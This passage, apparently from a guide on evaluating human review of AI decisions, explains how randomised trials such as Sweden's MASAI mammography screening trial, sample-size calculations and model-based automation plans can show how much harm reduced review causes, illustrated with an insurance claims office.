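The most direct way to find out how much worse an office's results would be with less review is to reduce review for some cases, chosen at random, and compare their results with the rest. Even accurate auditors can't tell the office this. In the claims office, a computer could randomly assign each new claim either to the usual five-minute check or to no check. Both groups would then have about the same mix of simple, difficult and fraudulent claims, so review would be the most likely cause of any large difference between them.

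The office has to compare outcomes that neither the AI nor the reviewer decides. It could count claims that an ombudsman later orders it to pay, and payments that the police later link to fraud. These reveal only some of the mistakes, so they are a poor measure of the AI's error rate, but they still allow a fair comparison if the same share of mistakes comes to light in both groups.

Review can also prevent errors by making other people more careful. A trial can measure this effect only if those people know which claims will go unchecked. The same team maintains the AI for both reviewed and unreviewed claims, so a trial that assigns individual claims to each group can't show whether that team would become careless without review. To test that, an insurer would have to assign whole branches to each group, and each branch would need its own AI team.

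### Sweden's breast screening trial

The best example so far is the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). MASAI tested whether an AI could pick out the scans that needed only one reader.

A computer assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that, among the first 80,000 women, only one radiologist read 92% of the AI group's scans.

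Radiologists saw the risk score before they decided. If a scan scored 8 or more, they first looked at it unmarked and could then see the areas that the AI had marked as suspicious. Lång and colleagues intended the AI to influence radiologists. They expected low scores to discourage needless recalls and high scores to make radiologists less likely to miss a cancer. As a safeguard, they could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5.

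The screening results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The final count of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI group | Control group |
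|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. At 50 readings an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, that saved about 970 hours of radiologists' time.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

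Suppose the AI gives a low score to a woman's scan with a faint tumour, and the radiologist also sees nothing wrong. An agreement rate would count this as a success, and a count of cancers found at screening would leave out the tumour. If she notices a lump a year later and a biopsy confirms cancer, the trial counts an interval cancer in her group. The biopsy result doesn't depend on what the AI or the radiologist concluded, so interval cancers can reveal mistakes that both of them made.

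Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan, so not every interval cancer is a mistake. The others may have been hard to see or may have grown later, but random assignment should spread these fairly evenly between the groups. False alarms matter too, because a programme could avoid most interval cancers by recalling nearly everyone. In MASAI, 772 women in the AI group and 765 in the control group were recalled and turned out not to have cancer.

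MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less reading. The AI group's interval cancer rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial passed because the upper end of that interval was below the 20% limit.

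The trial passed narrowly. If both groups had had 88 interval cancers, the confidence interval would have extended to a 34% higher rate with AI support, and the trial would have failed even though the groups' results were the same. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The trial supports only the conclusion that this way of cutting review probably doesn't cause many more interval cancers.

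The number of cancers found at screening is harder to interpret. The AI group had 76 more of them but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Both groups should have contained about the same number of women with cancer, so the AI probably found some tumours that would otherwise have been diagnosed only after the two-year follow-up, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm.

Detecting harmless tumours would also raise the trial's sensitivity figures. Gommers and colleagues report that screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, counting interval cancers as missed. If radiologists had found 65 more harmless tumours in the control group, its sensitivity would have risen to 77.9% with no benefit to patients.

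### What MASAI leaves open

In MASAI, a person still read every scan. The trial therefore supports using fewer readers per scan, but it does not support having people review a smaller share of cases, which is what the claims manager wants to do.

The trial also made two changes at once, removing most second readings and giving the remaining readers an AI's help, which may have made up for the loss. To find out what the second reader adds once the AI is in place, researchers would need a third group in which two radiologists read every scan with its help. The claims office would need a similar comparison, because its staff already work with an AI and the manager wants to know what would happen with less checking.

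In MASAI's early results, radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 women with AI risk scores of 1 to 7. They knew the scores were low when they read these scans and may have missed other cancers, so the low count doesn't show that a hospital could safely stop reading low-risk scans. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version of the AI, in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had the top score, but only 45% of interval cancers did. Some of the other interval cancers were probably not visible at the time of screening. Even so, the AI looks much better when judged by the cancers that radiologists found than by the ones they didn't.

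*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of 31,301 women that tested a larger cut. The AI passed low-risk scans without any reader, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. This strategy reduced reading work by 64% and found 15% more cancers, but it also recalled 15% more women, which failed the trial's non-inferiority test. Two radiologists also read every scan in the usual way, so no woman depended on the AI alone and the researchers could compare both strategies on the same scans. Because of this safeguard, the trial can't show what happens to women whose scans nobody reads.

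MASAI's results may not apply everywhere. The trial used one AI and one type of mammography machine. Radiologists at a single hospital unit in Malmö did all the reading, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) notes that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

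### Reviewers who change during a trial

MASAI assigned women to groups at random, but the same radiologists read scans from both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. If working with the AI made them less careful when reading without it, the control group's results would have been worse, making the AI look better. If they learned from the AI what to look for, the control group's results would have improved.

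Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split the effect of algorithmic assistance into an immediate effect, when someone first gets help, and a habituation effect, which comes from having used it before. They found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such assistance dealt with changes in behaviour from repeated use. Suppose an AI prevents 2 errors in every 100 decisions at first, but after a year its users check less and make 3 more. They would then make 1 more error per 100 than without the AI, but a short trial would have measured only the benefit.

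To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning people instead of cases. Some people would always have the AI's help, some would never have it, and the rest would gain or lose it at different times. Comparing people who have just lost the help with people who never had it would show whether their own skills had changed. This design gives a less precise result, and an office with ten reviewers would barely have enough people to fill the groups.

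Researchers can also look for these effects in an ordinary trial. *Man and machine* (2026) mentions the first field trial of AI risk assessments in court, which randomly varied whether a judge received the algorithm's help. According to Wang and Baiocchi, the trial's researchers found no evidence that help in earlier cases affected later decisions, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

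### How many cases a trial needs

Small differences in harm take large trials to detect. If p₁ is the harm rate with full review and p₂ the rate with less, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices: a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (the trial's "power") of detecting the difference if it is real. The table shows how long the claims office would take to collect enough claims if it split its 10,000 a month equally between the groups.

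| Harm with full review | Harm with less review | Claims per group | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 2 weeks |
| 1% | 1.2% | 43,000 | 9 months |
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 431,000 | 7 years |
| 0.01% | 0.012% | 4.3 million | 72 years |

In the second row, the 43,000 claims with less review would lead to about 86 additional harms. If those claims got no review at all, the office would also save 3,600 hours of checking. It would then learn that review takes about 42 hours to prevent one harm, and could use that figure to decide whether the checks are worthwhile. Before starting the trial, it should set a stopping rule, as MASAI did, in case the harm is much greater than expected.

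The manager already plans to check a random tenth of claims. To make this a trial, the office would only have to record how the checked and unchecked claims turned out, and keep each check at five minutes so that the trial tests the present kind of review. But because the groups are so unequal, the trial would need about 22,000 checked claims and 198,000 unchecked ones to tell a rate of 1% from 1.2%. That would take 22 months, instead of 9 with equal groups.

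Assigning whole branches requires even more claims, because claims from the same branch tend to be similar. If each branch contributes 1,000 claims and the correlation between them is only 0.001, the trial needs about twice as many claims as it would if they were assigned individually.

### Predicting which cases to automate

Each trial tests one plan, and an office has many to choose from, depending on which cases it automates and what it shows reviewers. In their study of fact-checkers, Agarwal and colleagues offer a way to predict the results of many plans from one experiment. They call it a sufficient-statistic approach, because a single curve contains everything about people's behaviour that the designer needs. The steps are:

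1. Have the AI give each case a probability, x, that the answer is "true". Use cases with known answers to calibrate it, so that 80% of the statements rated at 80% really are true.
2. Show people the AI's probability and measure how often they are right at each value of x. This gives the curve V(x).
3. Compare V(x) with the AI's own accuracy, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let the AI decide where it does better, and give the other cases to people.
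4. Use the shape of the curve to decide how much to tell them. If precise probabilities lead to better decisions on average than vague ones, show people the exact figure.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or on which cases are sent to them.

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each from a collection based on Wikipedia. They could look things up and earned a bonus for correct answers. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had no internet access. When it put the probability that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment clearly helped. At 81%, people were right 79% of the time and would have done better to follow the AI. The curve of human accuracy against the AI's probability implied that the AI should decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

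People spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it was completely unsure about. They did worse than the AI when it was confident, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort lowered their accuracy only slightly. The main problem was that people trusted their own judgement too much. Correcting that would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would have added only 0.1. Radiologists in the earlier X-ray experiment had the opposite problem, so a remedy that works for one group of reviewers may not help another.

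In the second stage, about 2,000 other people tested the predictions. The table gives accuracy under four of the five plans.

| Plan | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people judge the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

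The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, slightly more often than people who judged every case with its help. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and cut people's time by more than half.

Agarwal and colleagues also used the 2024 curve to predict results with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which with web access was right on 86.4% of statements. The best plan would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but would add less than half a percentage point to accuracy. Having people decide everything with Sol's help would reduce accuracy to 83%.

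These predictions are less certain than the earlier ones because nobody tested how people would behave with Sol. They might trust it more or check it less. Some of Sol's apparent errors also came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers, which accounted for 12 of the 20 errors the researchers examined.

A claims office could use the method if its AI gave calibrated probabilities and the office had claims with independently established answers. Past decisions by staff who had seen the AI's proposals can't serve as those answers because of incorporation bias. The version in the experiment counts every mistake equally. Agarwal and colleagues allow for other goals, and an office would probably want to give a wrongful refusal of urgent treatment more weight than a small overpayment.

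### When a trial is impossible

An organisation that can't assign review at random, perhaps because the law requires a person to check every decision, might compare cases that already get different amounts of review. But these cases usually differ in other ways too. At Meta, for example, a system called RADAR automatically reviews code changes and has approved more than 331,000. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that median review time was 35% shorter than for changes reviewed by people. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, which would probably be quicker to review and cause fewer faults whoever checked them. A fairer test would send a random share of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers.

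*Man and machine* lists several designs that researchers have used to study AI in courts without running a trial. One is regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. If the claims office checked only claims above £1,000, it could compare claims for £990 with claims for £1,010, which should be much alike. The result would be weak evidence about claims for £50,000, and the comparison would fail if customers knew the limit and claimed £999 to avoid a check. Another design compares results before and after a change in review, but anything else that changed at the same time could explain the difference. Where courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can also compare judges who override the algorithm often with those who do so less often, since both groups should receive similar cases.

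Results on harm can also arrive too late to be useful. The MASAI team published its final results more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. In a similar trial, an office that updates its AI every few months would get results for a system it no longer used. Earlier outcomes can help if there is good reason to think they predict the later harm. The MASAI team also planned to store its mammograms so it could run newer versions of the AI on scans with known outcomes. That would show how a new version scores the scans, but not how radiologists would respond to it.

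When harms are too rare for a trial, the office can estimate how many serious errors review prevents. It can use blind audits, concentrated on the most dangerous cases, to estimate how often these errors occur, and planted errors to estimate what share reviewers catch. If serious errors occur once in 10,000 claims and reviewers catch 30%, review prevents about three per 100,000 claims. Both estimates may be rough, but the office could make them without waiting 72 years.

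Some harms go unnoticed because a customer whose claim is wrongly refused may give up. The office could run a trial and have blinded auditors judge the outcomes. But to detect the difference between its present review and none, it would need about 39,000 audits, or 19,500 hours of work at half an hour each.

Auditing only the overrides would take much less work, since approving a proposal leaves the outcome as it would have been without review. An auditor who doesn't know which answer came from the AI and which from the reviewer could judge a month's 100 overrides in about 50 hours. Subtracting the harmful changes from the improvements would give the direct effect of review, but not its effect on how carefully other people work.
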